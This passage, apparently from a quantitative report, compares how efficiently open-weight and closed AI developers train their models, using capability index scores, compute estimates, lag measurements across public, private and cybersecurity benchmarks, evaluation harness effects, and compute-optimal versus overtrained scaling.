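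The same k provides a rate of exchange between compute and ECI points. In the paper's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 ECI points and one unit to about 23.8. This conversion reproduces the 2026 scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 to within about a point. Ten times the compute then adds

0.168 × ln(10) × 23.8 ≈ 9.2 ECI points

The Llama 3.1 slope gives 6.6 points and the Llama 2 slope gives 11 (all own calculations).

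### The four-month gap

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points between 1 January and 28 May 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In time, the lag averaged four months. To measure it, the researchers took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test was lenient, since an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled datasets. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher would lengthen the lag to six months. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points.

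Epoch AI thinks these figures may understate the gap, because leading closed developers don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests. The frontier has also moved since May. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

The gap is not a residual, because Epoch AI made no adjustment for compute. It is tempting to convert it anyway. At sixfold a year, four months of progress is worth

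6^(4/12) ≈ 1.8

so the closed developers' recipes would be 1.8 times as efficient (own calculation). That would be correct only if compute were equal, and equal for three models: the open model, the closed leader, and the older closed model that the open one has just matched. The open recipe would then be as good as the older closed recipe, and four months of better methods would separate both from the leader.

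If the open model and the closed leader had used equal compute, the 8-point gap would imply a multiplier of 10^(8/9.2), or about 7.4 (own calculation). This is much higher than the 1.8 derived from the four-month lag, because the frontier advances through larger training runs as well as better methods. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. Better methods at fixed compute accounted for 0.297 units, or about 7 points (own conversion). Four months of frontier progress therefore includes some growth in compute, which the factor of 1.8 leaves out. Epoch AI's lenient test for catching up also shortens the lag in months.

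Neither number applies if the closed leader used more compute, and it may well have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Company spending is little guide to the compute used in any single run, but a tenfold difference in training compute alone would predict a gap of 9.2 points. The observed gap of 8 points would then leave a residual of −1.2 and a multiplier of 0.74, slightly in favour of the open recipe (own calculation).

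### Four pairs

Epoch AI's 2026 table lists both a score and a compute figure for enough models to form a few pairs. It gives no compute figure for GPT-4o, so that model's row uses the Epoch AI range given earlier.

| Model | Access | Version tested | ECI (90% interval) | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | July 2024 | 129.1 (126.5–133.6) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Confident |
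| Grok-2 | Closed at release | December 2024 | 130.8 (128.2–135.3) | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Confident |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 133.1 (130.2–137.9) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| GPT-4o | Closed | May 2024 | 128.9 (126.3–134.1) | 1–5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 150.0 (fixed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
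| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |

In ECI points, the earlier formula for two models with different compute becomes

M = 10^(G/s) / R

where G is the closed model's lead, R is its compute divided by the open model's, and s is the number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. A multiplier above 1 favours the closed recipe. The results below are all own calculations.

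| Closed and open model | G | R | M at s = 9.2 | M at s = 6.6 | M at s = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 and Llama 3.1 405B | 1.8 | 0.79 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | −4.2 | 3.0–15 | 0.02–0.11 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.03–0.14 |
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b | 9.2 | 13 | 0.74 | 1.9 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 11 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Grok-2 and Llama 3.1 405B come closest to a comparison at equal compute. Grok-2 scored slightly higher with slightly less compute, so its training looks about twice as efficient. However, the score intervals overlap heavily, and each compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks 1.8 times as efficient as the same Llama model, but Epoch AI originally inferred Claude's compute from test scores, so that result is partly circular.

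DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o with less compute, so the residual favours the open model at any positive slope of capability against compute. GPT-4o's recipe would be more efficient only if the model had used less than about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the low end of Epoch AI's range (own calculation). On these figures, DeepSeek's recipe was 9 to 44 times as efficient as GPT-4o's.

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b make an unusual pair because OpenAI trained both and released them two days apart. If OpenAI had used the same recipe for each, the multiplier should be about 1. The result of 0.74 is close to that, and the difference in compute can account for the whole 9-point gap. But the result depends heavily on how many points a tenfold increase in compute is assumed to add. In Epoch AI's 2026 table, the Llama 3.1 models gain about 12 points per tenfold increase between 8 and 70 billion parameters,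 but only about 5 between 70 and 405 billion. At the lower rate, the multiplier for the OpenAI pair would be about 4.5 (own calculation), which would suggest that OpenAI kept some of its best methods out of the open model.

GPT-5 was also only slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5, although it used 11 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimates. The direction of this result is less certain than for DeepSeek-V3, because an estimate graded "Speculative" could be off by a factor of 31, and overestimating GPT-5's compute about sevenfold would reverse the result.

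The pairs include only models for which Epoch AI could find the numbers, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 attracted attention partly by doing well with little compute, so the pairs are not a random sample. A different pair can give the opposite result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 142.0 with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta's open Llama 4 Scout, from April, scored 130.6 with 4.1 × 10²⁴. The multiplier is 2.2 in favour of the closed model (own calculation), although part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead comes from its ability to reason at length before answering.

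### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning successor R1 drew wide attention in January 2025. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* says that perhaps the most interesting thing about R1 was that a relatively small team made it on a relatively small budget. *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses DeepSeek to illustrate how a company with little compute can compete by using it more efficiently.

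Some people doubted DeepSeek's reported training compute, partly because Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and scored clearly lower. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found the reported figure credible, since DeepSeek's cluster could have performed that many operations in the 55-day run at only 23% of its peak. Epoch AI attributed the difference between the models to DeepSeek's better architecture and possibly better data.

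Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that the model was nothing out of the ordinary. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and was making a case for restricting chip sales to China. The argument went in four steps:

1. The cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year.
2. DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024, while Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before January 2025. An equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less.
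3. V3 was worse than the leading American models, by an amount worth about a factor of two in compute.
4. A cost eight times lower would therefore be on trend, and DeepSeek's saving was probably no larger than that.

The compute figures fit the last step surprisingly well. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 8.2 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 (own calculation). Amodei also wrote that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for the model.

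The weak point is the claim that V3 was worse by a factor of two. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the Hugging Face website, objected that the Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was a newer version, sometimes called 3.6, not the original. The ECI supports the distinction, with V3's score of 133.1 falling between the June 2024 version's 130.0 and the October version's 134.4. V3's shortfall against the October version is equivalent to a factor of about 1.4 in compute. After allowing for differences in score, V3 was 6 times as efficient as the October version and 18 times as efficient as the June version. Amodei's trend explains only a factor of 3 or 4 (own calculations, assuming that both versions of Sonnet used the same compute).

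Whether that makes V3 exceptional depends on how fast efficiency normally improves. Amodei put V3 close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the expected gain over that period is 2.8 to 4.5 times, and V3 would be ahead of the trend. At MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year, the expected gain is 5 to 30 times, and V3 would be typical of efficient new models (own calculations). A reader of MIRI's post objected that its rate was too high, partly because developers of later models are more likely to have optimised them for benchmarks. If DeepSeek did so, V3's own score would be inflated too.

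Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency. That would make its training recipe about as efficient as those of GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in the matched pairs it appears well ahead of both. The pairs depend on doubtful compute figures for the closed models. If Sonnet used a third of the compute Epoch AI estimated, V3's advantage over the October version would fall from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2, and Amodei would be right that V3 was at best on trend (own calculation).

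Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with another open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, provides a check that doesn't depend on compute figures for closed models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 127.5 with 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so DeepSeek's recipe was about 8.5 times as efficient (own calculation). Llama 3.3 70B came out only 20 days before DeepSeek-V3, so release date can't explain the difference, unlike in the earlier comparison with Llama 3.1 405B.

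### Matching by date

The dispute shows why a fair pair needs similar dates as well as similar compute. A developer who trains a model six months later can use newer published research, better data and newer tools. This shared progress looks like an advantage of the open recipe if the open model is later, or like the closed developer's private knowledge if the closed model is later.

Suppose that shared progress reduces the compute required by a factor of g each year and that the open model appeared t years after the closed one, with t negative if it came first. The multiplier adjusted for date is

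M × g^t

At sixfold a year, the four pairs change as follows (own calculations at 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute):

| Closed and open model | Open model's release relative to closed | M before | M after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 and Llama 3.1 405B | 4.7 months earlier | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 7.5 months later | 0.02–0.11 | 0.07–0.35 |
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b | Same week | 0.74 | 0.74 |
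| GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 5.7 months later | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Grok-2's advantage over Llama disappears when the correction uses December, the date of the version Epoch AI tested. However, xAI first announced Grok-2 in August 2024, only three weeks after Meta's release, and with that date the multiplier would be 1.8. The December date overcorrects if xAI changed only the post-training in between, while the August date undercorrects because the December score includes the later improvements. The date of training would be a better basis than either, but developers seldom disclose it.

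DeepSeek-V3 keeps its advantage over GPT-4o under most assumptions. Even if GPT-4o's training compute was at the low end of Epoch AI's range, shared progress would have to exceed about 32-fold a year to explain this advantage (own calculation).

Correcting for date removes only the average trend. Ho and colleagues compare two closed models, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that difference were a month of progress, efficiency would improve 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. OpenAI and xAI probably differed in efficiency, or one of the compute figures is wrong. Efficiency gaps among closed models can therefore be as large as those between closed and open models.

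Open and closed models released in 2026 can easily be matched by date but not by compute. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, but neither has a compute figure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released the same week, has a compute figure but no ECI score. The best available substitute is to calculate how much compute an open model's recipe would need to match a closed model's score. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 nine days after Kimi K2.5, and Opus scored 155.3, which is 7.1 points higher. Moonshot would have needed about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach that score with Kimi K2.5's recipe. If Anthropic used less than that, its recipe was more efficient.

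Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4.x models, about 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would give a multiplier of 0.46. If Opus 4.6 is among the models that Anthropic says it trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, the multiplier is above 0.34 (own calculations). Anthropic could settle whether the multiplier is above or below 1 by stating whether Opus 4.6 took less or more than 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though that threshold depends on the assumed return to compute.

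## How the choice of test changes the residual

A model's training compute is the same whichever test an evaluator runs. If a closed and an open model score about equally on one test and far apart on another, training compute cannot explain the contrast. The earlier formula, log₁₀(M) = g / b − log₁₀(R), makes this precise. Writing it for two tests and subtracting one from the other gives

log₁₀(M₁ / M₂) = g₁ / b₁ − g₂ / b₂

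The multipliers from two tests of the same pair of models both include R, the ratio of the models' training compute. R cancels when the multipliers are compared, so an analyst doesn't need to know how much compute OpenAI or Anthropic used. The slopes (b) don't cancel, so a larger gap in log-odds (g) does not by itself mean a larger multiplier.

Measuring the lag in months avoids the slopes, because each test supplies its own history of closed scores.

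### Private and public tests

Open models look close to closed ones on composite scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model released 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

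The gap between closed and open models is wider on private tests, whose questions the public can't see. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 8 private and 9 public benchmarks. It sets score thresholds on each one, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The analysis uses about 110 such gaps.

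Open models trailed by roughly 8–10 months on the private tests and 4–6 months on the public ones. The gap on both sets was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The contrast is suggestive, but the two groups of tests differ in more than secrecy. All three benchmarks that the authors class as reasoning tests are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look like a weakness on private tests. The evaluators also didn't all test the same models. If nobody ran the best open model of the day on a private test, the recorded date for open models reaching a threshold can be too late. The authors had Claude Opus 4.7 reject thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the result, but they overruled it in several cases, always to include a data point. They also acknowledge that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run (a "winner's curse"), and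 that closed models get more chances at one because evaluators usually test more of them.

Some of the scores are doubtful too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge, every open model that was first to cross a threshold did so with a score from a public or self-reported source, which may overstate how well open models do. Among the private tests, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation sends its ARC-AGI questions to commercial interfaces during testing, so they could leak to closed developers. These biases would shorten the public gap and lengthen the private one, so the real contrast may be smaller than the published one. A single evaluator ran six of the tests, three public and three private, in a comparable way, and the authors have released their data and code. Rerunning the analysis on those six would test the claim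 better, although with far fewer data points.

One reader asked in the comments how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, could produce a gap of ten months on ARC-AGI-2 when Grok 4, released the previous July, had outscored it. The authors answered that they date every gap to the open model that closes it. A model that passes several thresholds at once also closes old gaps that no earlier open model had closed. The figure of 8–10 months therefore measures how long a gap typically lasts, and the newest open model may be fewer months behind.

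Evaluators also disagree. A commenter listed ARC-AGI-2 results from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, which gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. The ARC team's figure for GPT-5.5 was 85%. The authors declined to combine the two sets of results because the test conditions differed. They were right to be careful, since the six-point difference between the two GPT-5.5 scores is 0.41 in log-odds, nearly as much as the gap between the closed and open models in the invented example of 70% against 60% (own calculation).

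### Cybersecurity

Several groups have measured the gap in cybersecurity. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported results in *The Epoch Brief* from a version of the ECI that uses only cybersecurity tests. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, puts the lag at six to seven months. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on the general index.

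Part of the difference comes from the end date used to measure the lag. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and counting to that date instead of October gives a lag of about four to five months (own calculation). Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, on two kinds of cybersecurity test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second kind of test uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far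 as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did even worse on the range's long attack, falling below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. But the model's training compute is the same on both tests, so it can't explain why the model keeps up with a newer Claude model on the short tasks than on the range.

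AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The LessWrong analysis found a widening gap over much of the same period. Both findings could be right, since the two analyses measured different skills. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model on cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

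### Contamination and tuning

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test's questions or answers. Tuning, which is less blatant, means that a developer trains on tasks that resemble a public test or keeps whichever version of a model does best on it. Both raise the score by more than they raise general ability, so the calculation includes them in recipe knowledge even though they don't fit the definition.

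Either one can change a multiplier considerably. In the invented example, where the closed model scored 70% and the open model 60%, the multiplier was 3.6. If tuning had added five points to the open model's score, its true level would be 55% and the multiplier would be 6.4 (own calculation).

Epoch AI considers it plausible that developers of open models tune more aggressively to public tests, and the LessWrong post raises the same suspicion. The evidence is mostly indirect. An open model that does worse on private tests may have been tuned to the public ones, or it may be worse at what the private tests measure.

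Tuning to public questions can't fully explain why the gap between open and closed models varies from test to test, because the gap also varies among private tests. *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), a post by the investment firm Gradient, compares Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the best closed models on private tests by the evaluator Vals AI, which runs every model in the same way. At extracting answers from long credit agreements, K3 scored 71.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 71.8%. On legal research, K3 scored 44.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55.3%. The gap in log-odds is 0.01 on the first test and 0.45 on the second (own calculation). Something about the subject matter must therefore also affect the gap.

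### What developers train on

Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, thinks post-training explains much of why the residual depends on the test. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning in "environments", simulated settings in which a model practises a task and a program scores its work. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and that the companies trailing them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Open models can therefore keep up on any skill if someone can build an environment that resembles the test.

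Lambert expects open models to struggle more in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are private, but says there is very limited evidence on these fields so far. In an earlier post, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), Lambert picked coding as the one area where open models would stay close, because there is plenty of public code and a computer can check whether a program works.

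Later results mostly fit this pattern. K3 was close to the best closed models on coding and well behind on legal research. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a post on Doubleword's company blog, calculated the lag on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. The average lag stayed just under five months throughout, so the average alone doesn't show either change.

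Lambert also presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American developers do, but calls it naive to think that overfitting explains their success. Lambert says that open models are very far behind on WeirdML, a test of unfamiliar machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but unexpectedly strong on many other tests.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are more optimistic about open models. They chose a different set of tests for each of three eras and measured how long open models took to match that era's first closed model. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for the agents that followed, and they conclude that the time halves with each era. That conclusion depends on which closed model they measure from. The 4.8 months are counted from Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out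 soon afterwards and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it.

The choice of tests matters here as well. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, about twice the 4.3 months in the LessWrong example. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their tests for agents, but they prefer Fable 5 for their own work, partly because of its better product design. Like Lambert, they also note that developers can easily raise scores on public tests by building environments that closely mimic the tasks.

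### How evaluators run the models

The same weights can get different scores on agent tests depending on the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, Moonshot reported 88.3% for K3 in its own harness. According to Gradient, Vals AI measured 80.9% in the harness it uses for every model.

Vals AI gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 84.6%, which is below Moonshot's score for K3 but above Vals AI's own score for K3. The 84.6% includes tasks that Opus 5 refused and a fallback system took over. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score to 81.3%, almost level with Vals AI's score for K3. An analyst could therefore report a lead for either model, or a tie, without any change in the models' training.

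Hosting can also lower open models' scores. Evaluators who want to keep their questions private often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other companies to run the models. According to the LessWrong post, these companies sometimes make small errors in running them that are hard to detect. This would affect private tests most, so some of the private gap may come from hosting rather than from the models.

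### Compute used at answer time

Customers can often choose how much effort a reasoning model puts in before it answers. At higher effort, it generates more tokens, checks more of its work and tries more approaches. This uses more inference compute but leaves training compute unchanged. The same model therefore has several scores at one value of C, and its residual depends on which score the analyst uses.

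For example, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours, meaning that it completed tasks that would take a human expert that long about half the time. When researchers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. The horizon has doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024, so the increase equaled about ten months of progress (own calculation). That is well above the 5.7-month lag for GLM-5, an earlier open model from Z.ai. Some of the rise probably came from the extra attempt, which could have helped even without more tokens.

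The effect on a multiplier follows from the same algebra. Suppose a closed model's log-odds rise by h for every tenfold increase in answer tokens. If it uses k times as many tokens, its residual rises by h × log₁₀(k), and dividing by b shows that the multiplier grows by a factor of

k^(h / b)

If h were half of b, using ten times as many tokens would multiply M by 3.2 (own calculation with an invented ratio). An analyst who compared a closed model at maximum effort with an open model at low effort would credit the closed developer with better training, perhaps wrongly.

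Analysts can't use the ECI to remove this effect. Epoch AI's table has separate rows for GPT-5.5 with no thinking, low effort and extra-high effort, but all three list the model's overall score of 158.2. An analyst who wants a score for one setting has to use results from the individual tests.

Giving both models the same token limit helps, but the cost of a token varies widely between models. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an evaluator could give DeepSeek's model about 71 times as many tokens (own calculation), so open models might look better at equal cost than at equal tokens. But on AISI's short tasks, each open model matched the same closed models at a limit of 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million, so the choice of limit seems to matter less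 when both sides get the same one.

### One pair with several multipliers

The gap between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5 varies widely between two security tests. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives scores from Z.ai's announcement. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In log-odds, Mythos 5 is 0.05 behind on the first test and 1.09 ahead on the second (own calculation).

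Nobody has published slopes for these two tests, so the calculation has to borrow some. Epoch AI's example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, at 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, gives slopes of about 0.75 and 1.88. If both models had used the same training compute, the multipliers would be as follows (all own calculations):

| Test | Mythos 5's lead in log-odds | M at slope 0.75 | M at slope 1.88 |
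|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| ExploitBench | 1.09 | 28 | 3.8 |

If CyberGym has the steeper slope and ExploitBench the flatter one, the same pair has a multiplier of 0.94 on CyberGym and 28 on ExploitBench. If the slopes are swapped, the multipliers are 0.85 and 3.8. Either way, CyberGym makes the two recipes look about equally efficient, while ExploitBench puts Anthropic well ahead.

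Neither developer has published its model's training compute. If Mythos 5 used R times as much as GLM-5.3, every multiplier in the table is divided by R, but the ratio between the two tests' multipliers stays the same. At R = 2, for example, CyberGym would favour Z.ai's recipe and ExploitBench would still favour Anthropic's, with either slope. ExploitBench would favour Z.ai's recipe only if R exceeded a threshold between 3.8 and 28, depending on the slope.

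CyberGym may also be too easy to separate these models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%, which puts three models from different companies within one point of one another. If the remaining tasks are faulty or nearly impossible, a better recipe could barely raise the score, and a multiplier near 1 is weak evidence about the recipes. On a third test, ExploitGym, Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-development tasks in six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130, which gives the ExploitBench result some support. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes the ExploitBench ranking as covering the models that Z.ai tested, so the developer of GLM-5.3 chose the comparison.

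Post-training probably accounts for much of GLM-5.3's profile. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Post-training focused on finding flaws rather than exploiting them could produce this profile, though Z.ai hasn't disclosed enough to confirm it.

An index that included both tests would give a multiplier between the two. With equal weights on a logarithmic scale and a slope of 0.75 for both tests, the multiplier would be 4.9 at equal compute (own calculation). Giving CyberGym more weight would bring it closer to 1.

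## How overtraining and uncounted compute distort the comparison

Overtraining can bias a multiplier even when the test is fair and the compute figures are accurate. Computation done before a model's own training began, which 6ND leaves out, can do the same.

### Compute-optimal training

Because training compute is C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the parameters (N) has to halve the training tokens (D). Training is compute-optimal when the balance between parameters and tokens gives the lowest pretraining loss for the budget. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 results favoured large models trained for relatively few steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes this to the researchers' reliance on the early stages of training rather than on finished runs.

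Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the advice in 2022, after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb. *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens was more accurate than one with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, at roughly equal compute.

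The optimum follows from the loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. At fixed compute, a larger N shrinks the second term but leaves fewer tokens, so the third term grows. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the compute-optimal point, a slightly larger model would gain as much from its size as it would lose from having less data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute if α and β are nearly equal.

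The formula leaves out the cost of running the finished model, about two operations per parameter for every token, which is why developers overtrain.

### What 400 tokens per parameter costs

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the 2022 training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They refitted the formula and got

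L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives the following (own calculations):

| | 20 tokens per parameter | 400 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 91 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.8 trillion | 8.2 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.0743 | 0.1251 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.0682 | 0.0394 |
| Total loss | 1.960 | 1.982 |

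A developer training at 20 tokens per parameter would reach a loss of 1.982 with 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the overtrained model used about 2.2 times the compute needed to reach that loss.

The developer may still save compute overall. Training at 400 tokens per parameter, it would need a model of about 31 billion parameters and 2.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the loss of the 91-billion-parameter model. The smaller model uses about 1.2 × 10¹¹ fewer operations for every token it processes, which would offset the extra training compute after roughly 10 trillion tokens (own calculation).

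The penalty depends heavily on which version of the formula an analyst uses (own calculations at 10²⁴ FLOP):

| Coefficients | Best ratio of tokens to parameters | Compute penalty at 400 instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper, as printed | 98 | 0.96 |
| 2022 paper, before rounding | 62 | 1.2 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 18 | 2.2 |

With the coefficients printed in Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper, 400 tokens per parameter looks slightly better than 20. The paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that this inflates the data term by about 13% at 10¹¹ tokens, which makes extra data seem more valuable than it is. The unrounded coefficients were also inaccurate, because the original fitting program had stopped too early. An analyst who copies the paper's formula would conclude that overtraining wastes no compute and would not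 correct for it.

### How far real models go

Many open models were trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) gives the ratios for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the other ratios are calculated from published parameter and token counts. The last column applies the refitted formula at 10²⁴ FLOP (own calculations).

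| Model | Tokens per parameter | Compute penalty relative to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 29 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 1.05 |
| Llama 2 7B | 290 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 400 | 2.2 |
| Nemotron-4 15B | 510 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,900 | 5.5 |

DeepSeek-V3's overtraining penalty depends on which parameters are counted. The model has 400 training tokens for each active parameter but only 22 for each of its 671 billion total parameters, and the second ratio would mean no penalty. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models, so it can't be used to decide which count is right.

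OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these ratios for their leading models. Nesov's revised guess of 60 tokens per parameter for Claude Opus 4.x would imply a penalty of only about 1.1 (own calculation). But closed developers pay to run their models for very many customers, so they have a strong incentive to overtrain them, particularly the smaller and cheaper ones.

### Controlled experiments

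Developers differ in data, architecture and much else, so a comparison of released models can't isolate the effect of overtraining. Gadre and colleagues held most of these factors fixed. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets, using ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. When they plotted the reducible part of the loss (L − E) against compute on logarithmic axes, each ratio gave a straight line, and the lines differed in height but had nearly the same slope. The penalty for a given degree of overtraining was therefore nearly constant across compute levels, which makes it easy to correct for.

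They then tested whether small training runs could predict the loss of large ones. From five models that took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, they predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss, although that model took 300 times as much compute as the five small ones together. The error was also 0.7% for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

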